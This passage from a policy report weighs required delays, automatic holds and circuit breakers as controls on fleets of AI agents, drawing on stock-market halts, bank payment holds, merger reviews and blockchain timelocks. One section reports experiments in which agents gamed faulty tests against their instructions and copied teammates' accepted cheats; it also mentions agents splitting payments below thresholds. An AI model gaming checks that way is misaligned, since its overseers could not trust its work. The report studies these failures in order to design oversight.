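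Their remedy is to batch orders, for example every tenth of a second, and run an auction in which everybody trades at one price. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster would then gain an advantage only from news that arrives just before the auction closes, about one piece in a thousand. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete on price. This part of the work is theory, because the data cover the race and not a batch market in operation. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, later used London Stock Exchange records that included messages from traders who lost the races, and estimated that eliminating these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

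The choice of who must wait matters at least as much as the length of the delay. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha imposed a random delay of one to three milliseconds on most orders but exempted some of the traders who posted prices, so they could withdraw a quote before a delayed order reached it. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that those traders benefited while trading costs rose across the wider market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found that the same change had no effect on market-wide trading costs. This disagreement is a reason to be careful with exemptions, even when they are meant to help defenders.

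For purchasing agents, batching would be most useful in a shortage. If several hospitals' agents compete for the last 10,000 masks, allocating orders once an hour lets the seller consider price or medical need, while first come, first served favors the hospital with the fastest software.

### Delays for payments and mergers

British banks have a power that fits the hospital example more closely. They must normally complete a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, amended regulations have let them take up to three more business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must form that suspicion by the end of the first business day, use the extra time to contact the customer or someone such as the police, and tell the customer about the delay. It must also cover any interest or charges the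 customer incurs as a result.

These conditions address the two ways a delay can fail, because the bank cannot let the payment sit and bears some of the cost of a false alarm. The rule would do little against the faulty fleet, though, because agents that misread invoices are not committing fraud, and a bank that sees a valid instruction from its own customer may have no grounds for suspicion. Because the power depends on suspicion, it is also narrower than mandated friction, which would apply to every new payee.

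The power's effect on fraud is hard to isolate. According to the trade body UK Finance, cases in which criminals tricked people into sending money fell by about 20% in 2024, but the power began after most of that year had passed. Banks also had to start reimbursing many victims in the same month, which gave them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments even without the power.

The waiting period for large US mergers, by contrast, applies whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The antitrust agencies can end it early or extend it by demanding more information. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies reported 3,152 deals and the agencies made such demands in 47. The agencies therefore left alone nearly all the deals that waited after a first look.

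Requiring companies to report a merger and wait before completing it seems worthwhile, given what happened when Congress exempted smaller deals. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied a sharp increase in the size threshold that took effect in 2001. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose. Larger deals, which companies still had to report, showed no such change. The agencies could still challenge the smaller mergers, but they no longer received a notice and a month to read it. Wollmann's comparison cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the wait, and a rule for AI agents would probably need both.

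### Does software cool off?

The best evidence that waiting itself prevents harm comes from handgun laws. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared US states before and after changes to their waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. A second test, using a federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states from 1994, also pointed to fewer homicides. The estimated reductions in gun suicides were smaller, at 7% to 11%, and depended more on the statistical method.

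Luca and colleagues attribute the effect to a cooling-off period. A furious buyer may calm down within days, even if no official intervenes. But an agent that has the wrong account number will still have it after waiting an hour. Asking the model to reconsider may change its answer, but that takes a second run, which could start immediately.

The result does apply to the people who instruct agents. Someone who tells an agent to empty a savings account after a frightening phone call may reconsider, and someone who sets the wrong limit may notice the mistake. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realizes it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, when the negotiations began, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period before the deal became final would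 let the company cancel it. A second check of the agent's authority would also work, without making anyone wait.

A waiting period like those for handgun purchases makes sense when a person gives an agent an unusual instruction. For the thousands of acts that follow from an ordinary instruction, the value of a delay depends on the quality of the checks made during it.

### A delay that ran its course and failed

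Many blockchain projects, which run financial services through shared software, let holders of a digital token vote on changes to the code. A timelock then delays an approved change, often by two days, so that users can inspect it, withdraw their money or organize against it.

A required delay has worked at least once for people who were paying attention. In July 2024, voters in the lending project Compound narrowly approved a transfer of about $24 million in tokens to a fund linked to a large investor. Critics called it an attack. During the delay before the transfer could take effect, the two sides negotiated and the investor canceled it.

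Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, also had a delay. Its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority pass a change once the proposal was at least a day old. In April 2022, an attacker submitted one proposal that would hand over the project's funds and another that appeared to donate money to Ukraine. Nobody stopped either proposal over the next day. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion, bought enough votes, passed the change, took the money and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. The project lost about $182 million.

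The one-day delay failed partly because nobody who understood the proposal acted on it. It also came too early, before the vote, when the attacker had no votes and the proposal might have seemed hopeless. The vote and the transfer then happened together. During a delay between them, everyone could have seen a billion dollars of new votes behind a hostile proposal. For AI agents, the wait should likewise start once the details that determine the harm are final. Making an agent register a plan a day ahead would repeat the mistake if the agent could still change the amount, the payee or the number of copies at the last moment.

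### What people have proposed for AI agents

Several recent proposals would apply friction to AI, at very different points between the training of a model and a single payment.

Reid and colleagues come closest to the purchasing example, listing mandatory transaction delays as one possible control for markets where many agents might react to the same signal. Suppose an energy supplier cuts its price and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to another supplier. Reid and colleagues suggest that a delay between decision and action would damp this cycle and give suppliers and regulators more time to respond. They cite Hadfield and Koh, who discuss correlated errors and fragile markets but do not test a delay.

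Whether such a rule would damp the cycle depends on its design. If every agent waits exactly an hour, they will still switch together, using information that is an hour old. Itkin's simulations of delayed enforcement showed how acting on old readings can cause swings. Random waiting times or a limit on switches per hour would spread the agents out, and requiring them to check the price again before switching would keep them from acting on old information. A fixed delay is probably the worst choice for this problem, although it is the easiest to write into law.

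For deals between organizations, Reid and colleagues also list clearance periods and human review of deals above a chosen value. For agents on the open internet, they suggest that each organization set hard limits on how fast its own agents act and how many resources they use in total. To contain agents that copy themselves, they add limits on the number of agents and their cumulative spending. They describe these as options and make no policy recommendations.

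In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue for similar measures aimed at people. Their examples include a pause before a social media post appears and a question that tests whether a user understands what clicking "I agree" will do. They value friction only as a means of making people think. An agent could pass the comprehension test instantly while its owner understood nothing, so the owner would have to take the test.

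Frischmann and Benesch's legal argument may be more useful for agents than their examples. The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard to regulate speech, and regulating agents that publish or send messages will raise that problem. Frischmann and Benesch compare friction to laws that ban megaphones at night or require permits for marches. Courts review such laws less strictly if they apply regardless of what the speaker says. By that reasoning, an hourly limit on messages from any automated account is more likely to survive court review than a delay for messages about elections.

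Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would go much further and outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport argues that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and points to the 1,200 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The hospital group's fleet would be illegal, since it has roughly 100 times as many agents as Davenport thinks people can track.

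The number is a guess about human attention, and it doesn't suit some kinds of work. Ten agents that can transfer money are more dangerous than 1,000 that can only read catalogs. Davenport also mentions the 10,000 or so agents that OpenAI used to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. People can check a proof before anyone relies on it, so the swarm's main product would easily pass the reversibility test. But Davenport's worry about the agents' conduct is fair, because OpenAI could not rule out that they had accessed a human researcher's data. A cap on agents with access to outside systems would address that worry without restricting closed research. Davenport does not explain how anyone would enforce a ban or count the agents.

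An approval gate can also cover an entire deployment instead of each act. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes this for the US government. Congress would list sensitive uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To lift the ban for a system, the president would submit its design, safeguards, test results and permitted users, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill. Officials who knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. Narrow AI systems and all testing would have approval in advance.

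The case for this gate rests on scale. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, but an obedient AI system might do the work of an entire bureaucracy without anyone refusing. The obvious objection is that a gridlocked Congress would block good systems along with bad ones. LawAI considers this a reasonable concern and would give Congress its own AI research office, but it maintains that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. Gridlock is more tolerable for an AI prosecutor than for a hospital's purchasing software, because the old way of prosecuting people still works. The gate doesn't slow a system's individual acts once Congress has approved it, so Congress would have to write rate limits or an expiry date into the approval.

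### The 30-day window in the US

National governments have put only one of these ideas into effect on a large scale, and it concerns the release of models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told officials to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) notes that the practical delay may be longer than 30 days, because the public usually gets a model after the partners do.

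The window gives time to find a dangerous ability before millions of people can use it, which matters because developers cannot recall a model once its weights are available for download. But the order sets no deadlines for the government's responses, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026), published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes. A classified test determines which models count, so a developer can do little to challenge the result. Britain's payment rule, by comparison, specifies when the bank must have its suspicion, what it must do with the extra time and when it must explain itself.

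The order also expressly rules out a mandatory license. Later that month, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. The Center for American Progress says this made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and added that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. A developer that knows the government can force it to withdraw a product may see little choice about offering the 30 days.

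CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalized the framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government needs the full 30 days to test a model, or whether the testers use the time well. The window also has no effect on what agents do after release. Even if the hospital group built its whole fleet on a model that passed every test for hacking, the fleet could still misdirect 120 payments an hour.

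### Attackers and defenders

Required delays can slow the people trying to stop an attack more than they slow the attacker. In September 2021, a faulty update to Compound began giving away tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. Its developers knew about the error almost at once, but nobody could stop the payments because every code change had to go through a seven-day process of voting and waiting. The same process protected users from Compound's investor three years later.

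Criminals will also ignore any law that requires them to slow their agents down, so the law may hinder only defenders, as the safeguards in commercial models did at Hugging Face.

Both problems have partial solutions. The law can exempt acts that only reduce risk, such as canceling a payment, revoking a password or restoring an earlier version of a program. These exemptions need narrow wording, because attackers will present thefts as emergency repairs if they can. The delay should apply at the bank, the app store or the records office, so that it slows an attacker's agent as much as an honest user's. This works for payments because criminals eventually need a bank to move the money. It works much less well against computer break-ins, where the attacker needs nobody's permission, and a mandatory delay there would probably do more harm than good.

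### Splitting acts and moving away

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) found about 40% more US mergers than expected just under the value that triggers antitrust review. Bankers and lawyers had to negotiate each of those mergers, but an agent can split a $50,000 purchase into 250 payments of $200 in seconds. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, because smaller payments keep going through.

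The usual answer to split payments is to add them together. American law does this for cash. Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. For agents, a limit should count everything that one owner's agents send to one payee over a day or a week. The hospital group's new-payee rule already catches $200 payments, which a size threshold would miss. But an attacker could get around it by having an agent send a new account one dollar, wait an hour and then send the rest. The rule should therefore treat a payee as new until several payments have gone undisputed for, say, a month.

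Adding up works only if the system knows who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues describe how one party can register many identities and pass them off as independent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. A limit of ten agents per account would have little effect there. Banks are in a better position because they already have to identify their customers.

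Companies could also move their agents to a country with no such rules. How much this matters depends on where the delay or limit applies. If American banks must hold first payments to new payees, the hold applies whether the agent runs in Ohio or Singapore. US merger rules also cover foreign companies with enough business in the United States. A ban on large swarms is far easier to escape, since a company can rent computers abroad and keep serving the same customers. The 30-day window falls in between, because a developer could release a model elsewhere first, but most would not want to lose the American government's goodwill.

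### What honest users pay

The hospital group makes about 180 legitimate payments an hour to new payees, or nearly 1.6 million a year, and the delay would hold up every one of them. Suppose there are two faults a year and staff already respond within 45 minutes. Each fault would cost $18,000 without the delay, so the delay would save $36,000 a year. It is worth having only if it costs less than about 2.3 cents per legitimate payment.

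The delay would be worthwhile for most payments, since an hour's interest on $200 is about a tenth of a cent. But if one payment in 1,000 is urgent enough for the wait to cost $50, the average cost per payment rises by five cents and the delay loses money. Sending urgent cases to a person, as in the table, therefore matters more than whether the delay is 50 minutes or 60. If a bank didn't offer this option, its customers would soon demand that it scrap the rule.

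The same calculation gives a different result when a single mistake is severe. If the group's agents could order an irreversible change to a patient's treatment, preventing one error a year might justify many tedious waits.

Smaller organizations may pay more per delayed act, because a compliance team costs about the same whether it handles ten or 10,000. They can also have less access to the rules. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed its framework, so the big companies could prepare for a review that their smaller rivals had not read about. Publishing the rules would remove this second disadvantage without shortening the review.

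## Setting automatic holds that stop activity without a human decision

An automatic hold interferes less than a required delay because it suspends activity only when a preset condition, the trigger, is met. It also takes effect without waiting for people to decide, so it suits faults that leave only minutes to respond.

The designer of an automatic hold has to choose what to measure, how much that must change to trigger the hold, what to stop (one act, one agent or a whole market), how long to stop it, what ends the hold and who may override it. The table shows these choices for four American holds.

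| Hold | Trigger | What stops | Usual length | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price bands | The best price for one share sits at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | Trading in that share | 5 minutes | Nobody |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | All trading in shares and share options | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Nobody, under the ordinary rules |
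| Bankruptcy stay | A debtor files for bankruptcy | Most attempts to collect debts | Until the case ends | A judge |
| Bid-protest stay | A losing bidder files a timely protest | The award of a government contract, or work on it | Up to 100 days | The buying agency, with written reasons |

### Choosing what to measure

US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in one day. By 2010 the first trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow. In the flash crash of May 6 that year, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. The breaker did not trip, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms. Even a 10% fall would not have tripped it, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m.

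Some individual shares fell much further than the index. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a staff paper from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), report more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The only hold that helped was an automatic five-second pause in the main S&P 500 contract on the Chicago futures exchange CME, triggered by a rapid 5% drop. The government's investigation found that prices steadied when trading resumed.

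Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 barely affected prices. Staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth still ran an old program that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. According to the SEC's order against the firm, 212 customer orders turned into about four million trades in 154 stocks. The exchanges already had halts for individual stocks, but these did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the day, and only a few of the stocks moved far enough to trigger them. The size of Knight's own positions was a better measure. The firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to the system sending the orders. It accumulated positions worth more than $6 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2 million every second.

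On August 24, 2015, the market-wide circuit breaker tracked the right index, but some of the prices in that index were out of date. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m., past the 7% trigger then in force, but the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC staff summary, explains that the index used prices from each company's main exchange. At 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, so the index was still using the previous Friday's prices for the rest.

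A trigger based on the hospital group's total spending would miss the fault, because sending 2% of payments to the wrong accounts leaves the total unchanged. The number of payments to new payees would be a much better measure, as long as the count comes from the bank and not from the agents, because it would rise from about 180 an hour to 300.

### Setting the threshold

A fixed threshold can become too tight as the quantity it applies to grows. The 1988 breaker was set to trip if the Dow fell 250 points, about 12% at the time. By October 27, 1997, exchanges had raised the trigger to 350 points, but the Dow had risen so much that this was only a 4.54% fall. The breaker tripped for the first time that afternoon. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow fell another 200 points, and a second trigger closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that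 would have justified a halt. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds the next year.

China's experiment lasted only four days in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on January 4, the first day, and again on January 7, when trading ended within half an hour. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports finance professor Hui Chen's view that a threshold should suit a market's ordinary volatility. By that standard, China's threshold should have been wider than the American one, because Chinese shares normally move more, but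 it was tighter.

The 1997 and 2016 schemes also set the trigger for a long halt just beyond the trigger for a short one. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a reason to sell before the second one closed the market. The American triggers are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the 20% trigger ends the day's trading early.

False alarms sometimes come from a bad baseline rather than a bad threshold. American price bands limit how far a share's price can move from a reference price. Until 2016, the day's first reference price could be unrealistic if a share had no trades in its opening auction. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that trading pauses fell by more than 75% after exchanges changed how they set that price. For the hospital group, comparing each hospital's orders with its own history might remove more false alarms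 than raising the threshold would.

### Deciding how much to stop, and for how long

Exchanges began introducing the price bands in 2013 to replace the cruder halts for individual stocks that followed the flash crash. For most of the trading day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over about the last five minutes. If the best available price reaches the edge of this band, traders have 15 seconds to correct it. If they don't, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 of these 15-second warnings that year and 10,763 pauses, so nearly nine in ten warnings ended without a pause.

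This two-stage design is probably the most useful idea AI regulators could borrow from markets, since a false alarm usually lasts only 15 seconds. The evidence that the bands improve prices is weaker. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, which suggests that many pauses dealt with temporary shortages of buyers or sellers. But overall they found no reduction in canceled trades, which they used as a proxy for obvious errors, compared with the simpler halts.

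On August 24, 2015, the market-wide breaker failed to trip, but the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's. *Market Structure Risks Revealed in August 2015*, a critic's letter to an SEC committee, notes that trading in one fund advertised for its low volatility paused 11 times. Two funds tracking the same S&P 500 companies fell to lows that implied index levels of 1,829 and 1,480, although trading in the second had paused twice.

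A fund is worth whatever the shares inside it are worth, so pausing the fund does little good when traders cannot get reliable prices for those shares. Unreliable prices cannot be the whole explanation for the day's swings, because a fund tracking Nasdaq companies also swung wildly even though all of Nasdaq's shares had opened on time. Still, more than a thousand pauses in individual securities were no substitute for one well-judged market-wide hold. BlackRock, which ran the second S&P 500 fund, said the day had shown the limits of single-stock pauses during a market-wide event.

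The repeated pauses also raised the question of what should end a hold. At the time, other exchanges could resume trading a share after ten minutes even if its main exchange was not ready. In January 2017, the SEC approved an amendment under which a pause continues until the main exchange has reopened trading in the share (Federal Register, 2017). A commentator in Markets Media expected this and related changes to reduce repeat pauses. A purchasing hold that ended after an hour, whether or not anyone had fixed the agents, would have the same weakness as the old rule.

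The market-wide breaker got its first thorough test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It tripped on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, each time at the 7% level. On the 16th it tripped one second after the market opened. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities. After each 15-minute halt, every S&P 500 stock was trading again within another 15 minutes. The market still closed down between 5.2% and 12% on those days.

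The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, because prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. This evidence is weak because nobody can observe how those mornings would have gone without a halt, and the group's members run exchanges or trade on them. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the trigger and would probably have been fine without a halt. The market's further falls do not show that the halts failed, since a halt could not make the pandemic less serious.

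### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

The main theoretical objection to circuit breakers is the "magnet effect", in which getting close to a halt makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this could happen. Investors dislike being stuck with shares during a halt, when they cannot react to news. As the market nears the threshold, some sell early, and the price has to drop to attract buyers. That drop moves the market closer to the threshold, which gives more investors a reason to sell.

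Chen and colleagues then looked at trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the index neared a trigger, prices became more volatile, trading increased and sharp drops became more likely. This fits the model, though bad news can also cause all three. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks with their own daily price limits. By one measure, the pull of those limits increased sixfold as the market index came within 3% of its circuit breaker.

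Other researchers disagree. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect at 7% and 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on March 11 without reaching 7%, and that after the four halts it bottomed out at different levels, none of them 13%. But where the index stopped falling is weak evidence about whether people sold faster in the minutes before it reached 7%. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which has never tripped and would give investors the strongest reason to get out early. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that research on the subject had scarce data and weak methods.

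The magnet effect seems most likely where the threshold is tight and the halt is long, as in China. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level, and calculates that this would weaken the effect. Chen also suggests looking for direct signs of disorder.

AI agents could rush in the same way. If the group suspends all buying once daily spending reaches $30 million, an agent instructed to keep the shelves full has a reason to order early when spending reaches $28 million. The group can remove much of that incentive by keeping held orders in their original places in a queue, so that the hold only delays them.

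### Holds that begin with a filing

Some legal holds start when one party files paperwork, with no measurement needed. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing immediately stops most lawsuits, repossessions and debt collection against the debtor, before any judge has read it. This stay keeps creditors from racing to seize whatever they can. Criminal prosecutions continue, as does most enforcement of safety rules. A creditor can ask the judge to lift the stay, and if the request concerns property, the stay generally lapses 30 days after the request unless the judge extends it.

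People and businesses filed about 517,000 bankruptcy cases in 2024, and an automatic stay available on that scale is open to abuse. Some homeowners would file just before a foreclosure sale, let the case be dismissed, and file again before the next sale. First-time filers still get the stay immediately, but since 2005, an individual who has had one case dismissed in the past year usually gets only 30 days unless a judge extends it. After two dismissals in that period, there is no stay unless the filer persuades a judge to order one.

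US government contracting has a similar hold. A bidder who thinks an agency chose the wrong company can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. If the protest arrives in time, the agency must delay the award or suspend work, and GAO has 100 days to decide. The agency can override the hold if it finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances don't allow it to wait for the decision. After awarding the contract, it can also override the hold by finding that going ahead is in the government's best interests. The protester can challenge an override in court.

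Bid protest figures do not suggest that most companies protest only to cause delay, although the company that already holds the work has an obvious reason to, because the agency often extends the old contract during the stay. GAO received 1,803 cases in the 2024 fiscal year and upheld 16% of the protests it decided on their merits. Protesters got some kind of relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies corrected the problem before GAO ruled. *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements*, a RAND study by Arena, Persons and colleagues (2018), found that companies protested fewer than 0.3% of the department's contracts. The share of protests that got results stayed steady as their number grew, which would be surprising if the growth had come from baseless ones.

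There is much less evidence about abuse by agencies. They must tell GAO when they override a stay, but GAO's annual statistics do not include a count, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it happens. The overrides challenged in court are a poor sample, because protesters sue only when they think the case is worth fighting. A law that lets companies override holds on their own AI agents should require them to publish how many times they do so.

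A filing could also trigger a hold on an agent. For example, when a supplier reports that a payment never arrived, the bank could automatically freeze further payments to the account that received the money instead. The bank would then learn of a problem that it might not detect with its own measurements. Rivals could file false reports to block each other's money, though, so the bankruptcy rule for repeat filers would be worth copying.

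### The false-alarm problem

A false alarm is a hold or stop applied to harmless activity. When faults are rare, even an accurate screen produces many false alarms. Suppose the hospital group's bank screens all 6,000 payments an hour and holds the suspicious ones. The screen catches 90% of faulty payments and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. On an ordinary day, 0.1% of payments are faulty for reasons such as mistyped invoices, compared with 2% during the fault in the agents.

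| Per hour | Ordinary day | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty payments | 6 | 120 |
| Faulty payments held | 5.4 | 108 |
| Good payments held | 180 | 176 |
| Total held | 185 | 284 |
| Share of held payments that are faulty | 2.9% | 38% |

The screen is equally accurate in both columns, but on an ordinary day about 97% of its holds are false alarms because good payments outnumber bad ones a thousand to one. Checking every hold, at two minutes each, would occupy six people around the clock.

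Whether the screen is worth using depends on the cost of a false alarm. With payments averaging $200, it stops $1,080 an hour in bad payments on an ordinary day, or about $6 for each good payment it holds. If a false alarm costs the group and its supplier more than that, the screen loses money. During the fault, it stops $21,600 an hour, or $122 for each good payment held, and is clearly worthwhile.

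One way to improve the screen is to add a second stage, as the price bands do. If a different screen with the same accuracy checks the 185 held payments and releases those it clears, only about ten stay on hold, and nearly half of those are faulty. However, the two screens together catch 81% of faulty payments, down from 90% with the first screen alone. The calculation assumes that the screens make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on similar AI models.

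The bank can also hold the whole fleet when the number of individual holds in the preceding hour passes 240. If payments were independent of one another, the hourly total would rarely stray far from 185 and would reach 240 by chance only about once every two years. When the fault begins, the total passes 240 in about 33 minutes. A fleet-wide hold at that point would be far more likely to be justified than a hold on any single payment. Because payments are not really independent, a new hospital or the end of the financial year could also push the count past 240 when nothing is wrong, so the bank would need to adjust the baseline for events it knows about.

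### When agents copy one another

Counting holds works because it looks at the group instead of the individual. Group measures matter even more if agents learn bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether they do in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

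When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Cheating still spread, though less, when cheats were marked as rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

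Blocking a bad act stops its direct harm but lets every other agent still see the example, so a hold should probably also hide the record of the act until somebody has reviewed it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread, but has not done so. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did once the system had accepted it. An automatic hold before acceptance would leave time for such a warning.

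Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A trigger that held every agent with a cheating neighbor would therefore have been right 44% of the time, more often than the payment screen is during the fault, without anyone inspecting the held agents' own work.

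A regulator could not apply the same trigger to every fleet. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so holding its neighbors would have produced only false alarms. The cheating also did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming, and nobody has shown that purchasing agents would copy a teammate's fraudulent invoice as readily.

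### Acting before the evidence is complete

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators should act on less evidence than they would normally require when a fault can spread. In complex systems, interactions between the many parts can turn a small failure into a large one. The harm from delay therefore often multiplies, while the harm from acting early tends only to add up. The paper compares this to closing borders in a pandemic, which is most effective when officials have the least information.

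A simple rule shows how this changes a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss from waiting for confirmation if it is, and *C* the cost of a hold if it isn't. A hold is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which means that *p* must exceed *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

Suppose confirmation takes an hour and stopping the fleet for that hour costs $6,000, or $1 for each delayed payment. The steady fault costs $24,000 an hour, so the group should stop the fleet if the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being real. If the fault instead doubles every ten minutes and has already reached eight agents, it will reach 512 an hour later. At $200 to repair each additional agent, waiting costs about $100,000, and the group should stop the fleet if the alarm has more than a 6% chance of being real.

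Critics say precautionary rules sacrifice the benefits of new technology to avoid speculative harms. Kolt and colleagues accept that this can happen, and limit their argument to cases where harm is likely to spread quickly through connected systems. This limit is important because almost any AI system interacts with something, so a cautious regulator could call all of them complex. They leave the specific thresholds to future work. It would be reasonable to use the lower threshold when there is evidence that a fault has passed from one agent to another, or when a system is directly connected to something like a power grid, where waiting for that evidence might be too dangerous.

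### What carries over from stock markets

Exchanges have advantages that most operators of AI agents lack. They share one official price for each security, and they can halt trading in a security without first identifying the traders. They also rehearse halts. The organizations that distribute US prices run four circuit-breaker tests a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two.

The March 2020 halts were not perfectly coordinated. CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff listened in on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after each breaker tripped. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. If one bank in a payment network took a minute longer than the others to freeze the hospital group's account, another 100 payments could go out through that bank.

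How far the comparison holds depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that all belong to one organization, agents from several organizations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, which has no central authority. The hospital group can impose a hold on its own fleet more easily than an exchange can halt a market. Organizations that share a marketplace are in roughly the same position as the stock exchanges, and would need to agree on a common measure and stop signal before an incident. On the open internet, there may be nobody to send the signal and no way to tell which agents should obey it. Holds there, like required delays, will have to apply at places agents cannot avoid, such as banks.

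Agents also differ from shares because a hold can interrupt an agent halfway through a job, whereas a share is unchanged after a 15-minute halt. If a hold stops a purchasing agent after it has dropped a hospital's old drug supplier but before it has ordered from the new one, the hold itself creates a shortage. Whoever designs the trigger therefore has to decide which jobs an agent may finish, and make sure a person gets a list of the ones it leaves unfinished.

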